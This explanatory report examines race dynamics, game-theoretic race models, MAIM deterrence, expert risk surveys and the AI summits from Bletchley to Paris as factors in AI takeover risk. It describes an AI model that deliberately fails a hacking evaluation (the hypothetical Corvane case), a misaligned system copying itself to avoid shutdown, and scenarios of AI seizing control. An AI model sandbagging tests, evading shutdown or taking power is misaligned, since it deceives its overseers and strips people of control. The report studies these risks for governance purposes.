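# Race dynamics and political coordination since 2020 as factors in AI takeover risk

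## Why coordination matters to whether misaligned AI takes control

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems, rather than people, hold the power to decide humanity's future. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The concern is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and whatever comes after it. Whether such a system could end up in control is partly an engineering question and partly a political one, because it also depends on whether the companies and governments that develop AI would agree to slow down or stop if the danger became clear.

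Race dynamics are the pressure on a developer or a state to move faster, or take less care, because a rival may get there first. They make failure more likely. The pressure is strongest on frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Since 2020 governments have held summits on AI safety, founded institutes to test models, restricted exports of the chips that supply computing power (compute), and opened talks between the United States and China. Companies have promised to stop under certain conditions, and in 2026 a few did pause parts of their work. It is much less clear how far any of this has made a dangerous system easier to stop.

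In *AGI safety from first principles* (September 2020), Richard Ngo named human political and economic coordination as one of four factors that would decide whether misaligned AI takes control. He advised against relying on such coordination.

### The second species argument

People control the world to a greater extent than any other species because human intelligence lets them run complex societies and deploy advanced technology. If they build machines that are better at both, and the machines do not want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo called this the second species argument. *AGI safety from first principles* breaks it into four premises:

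1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours, so that they aim at outcomes people would not want.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo claimed a significant chance of all this "without a concerted effort to prevent it", which is a good deal weaker than a prediction.

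The premise about control does not follow from the other three, because a superhuman, misaligned system still has to get power from people who might notice and resist. A later plain-language summary, *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, compares the premises to pillars under a roof, since the conclusion no longer holds if any one of them fails. So even if engineers fail to align a system, it matters whether people can keep it from taking control.

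Ngo's *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* includes an exchange in which two of his reviewers consider how hard it would be for an AI to take control by imagining a modern person sent back in time to conquer the world. Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that the best-suited person alive today would have something like a 10% chance of conquering the world of the 1800s. Max Daniel put the chance lower, partly because the person would eventually face organised opposition. Kokotajlo replied that organisation can help the attacker. By his account, the Spanish took the Aztec empire in two years by inserting themselves into its power structure, but needed about another century to subdue the Maya city-states, which had no single structure to capture. Historical analogies like this settle very little about AI, but the exchange shows that uniting does not automatically make defenders safer.

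In a 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo described losing control as AGI holding power over everyone in a way that does not defer that power back to humans. A government that lets an AI system run its electricity grid has not lost control in this sense, as long as it can take the job back.

Ngo described two kinds of disaster. In the first, which he drew from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, many AI systems gain influence within the existing economy and political order. People give them companies and institutions to run because humans are less competitive at the tasks that matter most, and eventually the misaligned systems together have more influence than humans and any aligned AIs. In the second, associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, a single AGI makes technological breakthroughs largely apart from the wider economy and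 uses them to seize control. Coordination to prevent such a seizure has to happen before the breakthroughs. A gradual loss of influence allows more time to coordinate, but there may never be a moment that everyone recognises as the time to act.

According to Ngo, four factors affect how likely either disaster is. Speed of development is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which could be very fast if recursive self-improvement sets in (AI systems building more capable successors with little or no human work). Transparency is how well people can tell what a system is thinking and what it intends. Constrained deployment means limits on where a system runs, what it can connect to and what it may do without approval. The fourth factor, coordination, is connected to the others. For example, one careful company can constrain its own system, but getting its competitors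 to do the same takes coordination. Ngo concluded in 2020 that until people have aligned AIs that are better than humans at safety and governance research, they can improve their chances of keeping control "via coordination to deploy transparent systems in constrained ways".

### Why Ngo expected little of it

His pessimism rested on a comparison with global warming. That problem is well documented and worsens gradually, yet the world has still not coordinated adequately to deal with it. The danger from AGI is harder to demonstrate, because that requires extrapolating from the behaviour of present systems to that of future ones that may differ in kind. A company with an unsafe but useful system and no technical fix for it also has strong short-term economic reasons to discount a speculative future harm.

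When Ngo spoke to Filan he added a point about reaction times. The world took decades to take global warming seriously, and even the coronavirus needed months or years to shift people's thinking. He expected a noticeable ramp-up before AGI but thought it could plausibly be shorter than that. Filan asked why anyone would press the button on a system they had good reason to fear. Some people would simply not believe the arguments, Ngo said. Others would believe them and still worry about economic or geopolitical competitors, and people who want to reach a powerful technology first are "going to cut corners". (Formal models of racing make that claim more exact.)

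Even so, Ngo argued in the same interview that the measures needed to slow AI down are not so different from things the world already does, such as monitoring uranium and its enrichment globally. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a trained model is a file that costs very little to copy, as Ngo pointed out elsewhere in the interview. He also conceded that a debate with Yudkowsky had shown him how much detail his views on governance lacked, and that any optimism he had would need much more specific plans behind it.

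Ngo thinks three conditions would change the odds. The most obvious is how long AI takes to go from human-level to superhuman performance, because more time makes it easier to build a consensus about what to do. The length of this transition matters more to coordination than to the rest of his case, since a treaty is conceivable in a decade but hopeless in a month. He told his reviewers in the *Commentary* that his argument for the danger would not depend very sensitively on whether the transition took a month or a decade.

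Another condition is visible misbehaviour by weaker systems. If a model of modest ability does something that would clearly be catastrophic coming from a more capable one, people no longer have to rely on a forecast. This helps only if the misbehaviour comes to light and the developer does not quietly patch the symptom and carry on.

The last condition is the number and kind of actors. Each additional actor makes agreement harder. Companies, governments and nonprofits also differ in how they respond to safety concerns, how cooperative they are, and how well they can keep a system constrained.

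Some people think this view concedes too much. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace argued that not building the dangerous machine was a basic and obvious option that deserved at least some consideration. She went further in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all call AI a huge and imminent risk while racing to build it. Grace asked what exactly would stop them if they decided together that they wanted a mutual pause. She offers questions rather than a plan, and she passes quickly over "the verification and policing details", which may well be the hard part. But her question is useful, because anyone who calls coordination infeasible ought to be able to name the obstacle.

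### Where things stood in 2020

There was very little political coordination to assess when Ngo wrote. No government had convened a summit on frontier AI safety, set up a safety institute to test models, or imposed chip export controls aimed at AI. Governments did found the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) that year, but it had no power to make developers do anything. GPAI's *Areas for future action in responsible AI* (2025) describes the partnership's purpose as running applied projects and providing a mechanism for sharing analysis, foresight and coordination.

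Few developers worked at the frontier in 2020. One rough marker is the number of models trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes two such models from 2020, Google's Meena and OpenAI's GPT-3, and more than 40 released in 2023. The 2020 figure is uncertain. The paper's summary gives 11, and a later edition of the same database, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), gives five by 2020 and 127 by 2024. On any of these counts, an agreement in 2020 would have needed only a small group of developers.

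The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, looked for every project trying to build AGI. Its *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* lists 72 of them in 37 countries, the largest with over 100 times the staff of the smallest. GCRI found no large government or military project and no sign that any state was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, so it expected governments to act mainly as regulators of private work. It saw some potential for cooperation because the projects were concentrated in the United States and allied countries. But it worried that companies, which ran a growing share of the projects, might put profit ahead of safety.

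By Ngo's conditions, the number and kind of actors looked fairly favourable in 2020. There also seemed to be plenty of time. As late as 2022, Ngo was deferring to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, of the funder Open Philanthropy, that put the median date for AGI at around 2045 or 2050. But there had not yet been any striking AI misbehaviour to focus people's attention, of the kind that occurred in 2026.

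### Five tests for an attempt at coordination

"Coordination" is too broad a term to measure. It covers both a summit communiqué and a law that lets an official shut down a data centre, though only the law can stop anything. The five tests below, which are this report's rather than Ngo's, split his single factor into questions that evidence can answer. Each attempt at coordination is judged against them in turn.

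- *Detection*: can anyone outside the developer learn in time that a system is dangerous?
- *Authority*: does anyone have the power to order a halt?
- *Reach*: does the halt cover everyone able to carry on the work?
- *Verification*: can each party check that the others have stopped?
- *Cost of stopping alone*: how much does a developer or state lose if it halts and its rivals do not?

Suppose a hypothetical company, Corvane, tests how well a new model can break into computers. The model does badly, but an engineer reads its working notes and finds that it recognised the test and failed on purpose. Customers are already using an earlier version, and the company is six weeks into training a larger successor.

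About thirty people know, all of them employees. Corvane hired an outside evaluator, but she saw only the scores, which look fine. If the government hears of it from a disgruntled employee four months later, the successor will already have finished training and detection will have failed.

Suppose instead that an official learns of it the next morning. She can ask the chief executive to stop, but if he can lawfully refuse, she has influence without authority. Even if she can compel him, her order binds only Corvane. One rival across town and another abroad use much the same methods and are perhaps two months behind, so their models may also deceive their testers. There may also be an open-weight model of similar ability. Its trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run it, and nobody can recall it, even by government order.

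Suppose both rivals then announce that they have stopped too. Corvane would like to believe them, but without inspectors or some technical check it has only their word, because a building full of chips can look much the same from the street whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. If the rivals are lying, Corvane loses customers, investors and probably staff, and the lead passes to companies that took the warning less seriously. An article in Time describes this fear that a pause by a safer lab would leave the future in the hands of a more reckless one.

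The five tests are not equally important. Detection comes first, because nobody will act to halt a danger they don't know about. A developer with a long lead may lose so little by stopping alone that it needs neither reach nor verification, at least for a while. In a close race, Corvane would lose a lot by stopping alone, and promises from rivals would reduce that loss only to the extent that Corvane could check them.

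### Slowing development and halting a running system

Corvane faces two separate decisions that are easy to confuse because the word "pause" is used for both. A pause is a temporary halt to some or all training, testing or release of AI models, and it matters a great deal which of these it covers.

Stopping the successor's training slows development and provides time, the first thing Ngo wanted more of. Because the successor does not fully exist yet, a delay of weeks or months in arranging the stop may be tolerable. Training at this scale also needs many chips in one place, which an outsider could count. Epoch AI lists 10,000 for GPT-3 in 2020.

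Switching off the version already in use is a different problem, because someone has to know where every copy is running and be able to reach all of them, possibly within hours. A misaligned system that foresees the shutdown has a reason to prevent it, and because it is software, it could in principle copy itself to machines its developer does not control. An agreement to limit future training would not prevent that. In a gradual takeover, shutdown is difficult even though nobody resists it, because hospitals, banks and ministries have come to depend on the system, and switching it off becomes more disruptive with each month of use.

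## How a race changes the risk developers accept

Even when Corvane isn't considering stopping, fear of losing its lead to a close rival may make it test less or release sooner than it would without competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure, and later models of AI races still build on it. The model can be used to work out how much safety a developer would give up to stay ahead, and what would make it give up less.

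### A race between two teams

Each team has a capability *c*, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

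A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it has to work out when the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake. To do that, the second team must set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The second team therefore holds back as long as

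*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader picks the highest safety level that satisfies this, so *s* = Δ/*e* whenever the lead is smaller than the enmity. With a larger lead it can afford complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without writing out these steps.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, the leader sets its safety at 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. The second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety to 0.05. Winning that way would be worth 0.05 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.25 × 0.2), so it has nothing to gain. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the second team would cut its own to just under 0.3 and win, because winning would be worth almost 0.3 to it and letting the leader win only 0.1.

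Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.4 lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%. But lead and enmity may not move independently. If the leader doubles its lead by means that raise enmity to 1, the chance of disaster is 60%. That is still an improvement, which gives some support to those who want the United States to hold a lead over China, but the added enmity cancels part of the benefit.

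In the original race, the leader's expected payoff is 0.25 and the second team's is 0.05. If both committed to complete safety, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise fourfold, to 1 and 0.2. But the second team could then break its word, drop its safety to just under 0.8 and win, for a payoff of nearly 0.8, so the agreement depends on the leader's ability to check the second team's safety.

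With the same numbers, a leader that insisted on complete safety without an agreement would lose to a rival with a safety level of just under 0.8. The chance of disaster would fall from 75% to about 20%, which people outside the race would presumably welcome. But the leader's own payoff would also fall, from 0.25 to 0.16, so a self-interested leader would not insist on complete safety.

### More teams and more information

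The model covers larger races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, µ. If the ceiling is high, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If it is low, a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. When µ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

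With that ceiling, and enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give an average disaster risk of 67% for two teams that know each other's capabilities and 83% for five. Extra teams make it more likely that one is close behind the leader. By this reasoning, the small number of frontier developers in 2020 was an advantage, and the growth since then has reduced it.

Adding teams can make the race safer in one case. When each team knows only its own capability, only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If skill also matters a great deal, the chance of disaster falls as teams are added. With a ceiling of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, it falls from 3% for two teams to 1.3% for five. This case probably does not apply to the frontier companies, because they publish test results and watch each other closely.

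Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the example with a ceiling and an enmity of 1, this ignorance cuts the chance of disaster for two teams from 67% to 50%. Partial knowledge can be more dangerous than full knowledge, though, so the statement in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more the teams know is too simple. With two teams and both the ceiling and the enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% if the teams know no capabilities, 78% if each knows only its own, and 67% if each knows all of them.

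This does not necessarily count against verification. Inspectors who checked whether a rival had stopped would probably also find out how far ahead it was, but the teams in the model have no agreement to inspect, so they can use knowledge of how close the race is only to race better. Armstrong and colleagues themselves point out that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to agree on anything.

### What the model leaves out

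The model's most important omission is that complete safety may be impossible. In the model, any team can achieve it by giving up enough speed, but in reality perhaps nobody knows how to align an AGI, however slowly they go. If the best available precautions gave a safety level of 0.6, a leader that went ahead would still run a 40% chance of disaster, even with no rival in sight. A long lead would give it time for research that might find better precautions, but that research is not in the model. Neither is the option of not building the system, because one of the teams always wins.

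The model also has simpler gaps. Its teams choose only once, whereas real developers watch each other and adjust for years. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other. The race ends when one team wins, although a real loser might go on to release a dangerous system of its own. Nobody outside the teams has any say, so no government can order a halt.

The link between speed and danger is an assumption of the model and not something it demonstrates. It is a reasonable assumption, since testing takes time. But the model is better for seeing which way a change pushes than for estimating any real probability, and a figure like 75% describes only the invented race. (How competition has changed what companies promise is a matter of record, and a later section deals with it.)

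### When self-interest favours a moratorium

People who think states must race usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out its payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state then does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, partly because racing raises the chance of catastrophe for the winner as well, and partly because one state's decision to race makes the other more likely to follow.

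Whether that objection succeeds depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between two states developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant tasks. Each state either races or pauses development to make the system as safe as possible. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers.

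A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and does the job that enmity does in the older model. A catastrophe costs both states *C*, whichever of them causes it. A state's expected payoff is therefore

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

where *s* is its own safety level and *r* is its rival's. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

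If both states make the same choice, the stronger one wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap in capability and a larger σ gives luck more influence. If only one state races, it gains 0.15 in effective capability, equal to the safety it gives up. When the states are otherwise equal and σ is 0.1, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

The table applies these formulas to two equal states when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1).

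| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Each state's payoff if both pause | Each state's payoff if both race | Payoff for racing alone | Payoff for pausing alone | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.45 | −0.06 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −0.53 | −1.04 | Both pause |

When a catastrophe is only as bad as a safe win is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When it is twice as bad, each state does best to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. When it is ten times as bad, each state would pause even if it knew the other was racing. The game changes from the first type to the second when a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and from the second to the third at about 8.9 times.

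If one state is instead ahead, with a gap of 0.2 and a cost of 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". The leader still wins 62% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is just under 6%, compared with 15% if both race. A lead can therefore make it worthwhile for the leader to pause alone, but it does not make the laggard pause too.

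A smaller prize makes a mutual pause easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, equal states can sustain a pause once the cost of catastrophe passes 0.8. A pause also becomes easier when chance decides more of the race, because a state then gains less by cutting corners. With σ at 0.2, the changeovers drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but that doesn't quite fit, because somebody always wins in their game.

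Allowing *C* to exceed 1 is less of a departure from the older model, in which a disaster is never worse than 0, than the paper suggests. Rescaling the payoffs so that a catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1 combines *W* and *C* into a single enmity of *W*/(1 + *C*). A state that comes to fear catastrophe more will therefore make the same choices as one that comes to mind its rival's success less. This is somewhat hopeful, since two governments that distrust each other might still both fear catastrophe.

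The game probably makes a moratorium look more attractive than it would be in practice. When both states pause, one of them still ends up with completely safe superintelligence, so a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each of them however high *C* is. A real moratorium might have to last for years without anyone getting superintelligence, and with no guarantee of a technical solution at the end. The game also treats each state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president facing a four-year election cycle may have shorter-term interests than the country does.

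The paper also argues that governments and the public increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Its evidence includes statements by researchers, new government safety bodies and a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. This is the weakest part of the paper, because its model depends on the harm from a catastrophe relative to the winner's advantage, and governments may come to see both as larger as AI becomes more capable. In 2025, for example, the US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI action plan. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

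### Three dangers, and whether China is racing

A state that is considering whether to race has more to worry about than the AI itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the United States could lose a race with China, could provoke a war, or could help to create an AI that nobody controls. (Dung also co-wrote the moratorium paper and *Against racing to AGI*, so the agreement among the three counts for less than it might.)

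The risk of losing needs little explanation. At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the American one.

A race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge the other's strength, and both could enter a conflict expecting to win. A state that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about this last possibility. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons, going to war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

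The winner of the race can still lose control of its AI, which is the danger that bears directly on takeover. A race would leave less time for alignment work and draw people and money away from it. It would also encourage secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and make the two countries less able to cooperate on safety research. Rendall and colleagues add that caution by most developers may not be enough, because the least cautious one can determine the outcome for everybody.

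They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China is obviously talking or acting in public as if it were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors probably believe the story, and the technology industry, which does much of the lobbying, has a commercial interest in policies that favour the industry. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since a government wholly committed to racing would hardly have let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China, even with conditions attached.

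Most of the evidence that the Chinese state is not racing to superintelligence is commentary by other analysts, and a secret programme would not show up in public statements. Some signs also point the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, and Roussel and colleagues mention a plan by Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, to work towards it with more than $53 billion of investment. But one company's plan does not amount to a national race, just as OpenAI's plans are not US policy. The safest conclusion is that nobody has shown publicly that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence, which does not rule out that it is.

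The distinction matters because believing there is a race can start one. In the middle row of the table, each state races only because it expects the other to. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race takes hold.

One suggestion is that states share what they learn about alignment, which they can do without an agreement. No state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the race model, a shared safety technique lets every team be safer at the same speed, provided that someone has found one to share.

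### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind, if states did not trust each other enough to pause and did not fear catastrophe enough to stop on their own. They proposed that states deter one another by threatening to disable any project that comes too close to superintelligence, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

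Under MAIM, a state would act to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, threatens retaliation after a nuclear attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares such action to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

The argument is that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overwhelm all the others, perhaps even neutralising their nuclear weapons. The others could not rely on its promise not to do so, and would therefore try to stop it from gaining that control. At present they probably could, because frontier development needs enormous data centres that are difficult to put underground, most developers have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. If every major state knows this, none can expect to succeed by rushing to build superintelligence.

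MAIM is meant to make the threat of sabotage orderly, because states left to themselves might strike early and in a panic. States would discuss in advance which activities they would not tolerate, start with milder sabotage before moving to more severe forms, and open their projects to some inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja consider fully autonomous recursive self-improvement the most useful line to draw. They also see it as a plausible path to losing control, and point out that even a state's allies would have reason to worry about it.

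Much of the criticism concerns whether the threat would deter anybody. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman of the think tank RAND and his colleagues object that a state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat and halts or carries on and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would show other states that it was determined to race.

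That reply weakens the proposal considerably, since the aim is now to delay the project and get warning of it rather than to prevent it. How well the proposal can prevent a project depends on how reliable the sabotage is. A sensible state would halt if an attack were certain to end its project, because racing would only waste money. But if an attack would only set the project back by a few months, a state that carries on keeps some chance of winning, while one that halts still loses everything.

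Other critics doubt that states would see the danger in time. David Abecassis argues that recursive self-improvement might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. Jason Ross Arnold warns that states cannot easily observe each other's progress and that a sudden jump could surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this would be true of any race, with or without MAIM. They are right, but this does little to defend MAIM. A state that cannot tell when its rival has reached the point that would justify an attack cannot credibly threaten one, and it may attack a project that was far from that point.

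Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether governments have the foresight to take such aggressive steps. Hendrycks and Khoja think they do, since intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. That is plausible for a cyberattack, but less so for a missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, where Rendall and colleagues' doubts about preventive war apply.

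If MAIM worked, it would give a state some power to halt a foreign project without that project's consent, which no treaty or law now provides. But it would rely on sabotage between nuclear powers, and the sabotage would have to become more violent as projects improved their defences. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will be a step towards verifiable agreements. They argue that wary states won't accept a voluntary halt until somebody can detect a violation and stop it.

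### How experts rate the danger

Models and strategic arguments cannot show how likely a race is to end badly, and there are no past cases to count, so the next best evidence is the judgment of people who study the subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then change their answers.

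One of the 24 risks in the survey was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states rush out AI systems for strategic or economic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe ones. The experts expected an average severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5 if organisations and governments took no new measures. This tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

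On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to assume that organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the figure fell to 7%. This was among the largest reductions for any risk. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%.

Saeri and colleagues caution that their design cannot show that race dynamics are unusually easy to fix, partly because a risk that starts high has further to fall. The survey also did not specify what the efforts would be, so each expert may have imagined a different set. And the lower figure assumes that developers and governments do take precautions, which a race discourages.

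"Catastrophe" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A disaster on that scale could fall far short of an AI takeover, so 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance that racing leads to one. Only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated it (34 to 163 people per risk), and specialists may worry more about their own subject than others would. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

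## The AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed expected practical precautions to more than halve the chance of a catastrophe caused by competition, but the survey did not specify who would take them. The most visible attempt by governments to agree on such precautions has been a series of summits that the UK began in 2023. Each summit ended with a non-binding declaration. The declarations record which governments were willing to acknowledge that people might lose control of AI, and what those governments planned to do about it.

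### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK convened the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023). Every country that attended agreed to a joint declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, plus the European Union. New Zealand joined the following year.

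The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration recognised that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that the harm could be serious, even catastrophic. No government had called a meeting on the subject three years earlier, so it was a real change for the United States and China to endorse a sentence about alignment. But it is one sentence in a text that also covers education, biodiversity and the digital divide, and the signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

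The governments promised very little. They resolved to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop "respective" policies, which could differ according to national circumstances. They encouraged developers to be as open as was "context-appropriate" about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. Corvane, the hypothetical company whose model failed a test on purpose, could have kept its discovery to itself without breaking any promise in the declaration, which gave no official the power to stop it.

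### Seoul, May 2024

At the Seoul summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces both texts in full. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' session but did not join the statement. The Bletchley Declaration therefore remains the only text in the series that mentions control of AI and has the support of both the United States and China.

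The ministers went further on loss of control than those at any other summit have. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks through its "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", such as by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying or adapting itself without explicit human approval. The word "propensity" means the text also covers what a system might tend to do on its own, which is the concern behind AI takeover. Most government texts about dangerous AI deal with what a person might do with it.

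The ministers also made the most practical pledge of the series, which was to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without adequate safeguards. If governments had already agreed that a model that hides its abilities from testers crosses such a threshold, Corvane's engineer would know that her finding was serious, and so would any official who heard of it. Without a threshold, everyone has to argue about what the finding means while the successor continues to train.

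A threshold does not stop anything unless somebody has the authority to enforce it, and the ministers gave nobody that authority. Even the thresholds themselves were only an "ambition", with proposals to follow before the next summit, in Paris. The statement that came out of Paris nine months later contains none. (Companies at Seoul promised to set thresholds of their own.)

### From safety to investment

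The signatories at Bletchley Park looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later host used that name. South Korea called its meeting the AI Seoul Summit, France the AI Action Summit and India the AI Impact Summit.

The summits' agenda had begun to broaden in Seoul. Leaders there described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals and argued that international discussions should cover all three. The ministerial statement still gave safety the most space, with six paragraphs compared with four on innovation and three on inclusivity.

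The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, begins by calling AI a "major paradigm shift" for societies and stresses that each country must own its transition strategy. Its priorities include access to AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation, and it gives safety much less space. It says that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety" and commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for progress in cooperation on AI safety, but it only notes the voluntary commitments made there. It does not mention loss of control. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, overstated the continuity when it described the text as building on Bletchley and Seoul.

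Diplomats had prepared the text in advance, and the version in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) went to EU delegations three days before the summit opened. Business Standard counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists 64, including China and the Vatican.

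The United States and the UK refused to sign the series' third declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government, which had started the series, complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough about national security.

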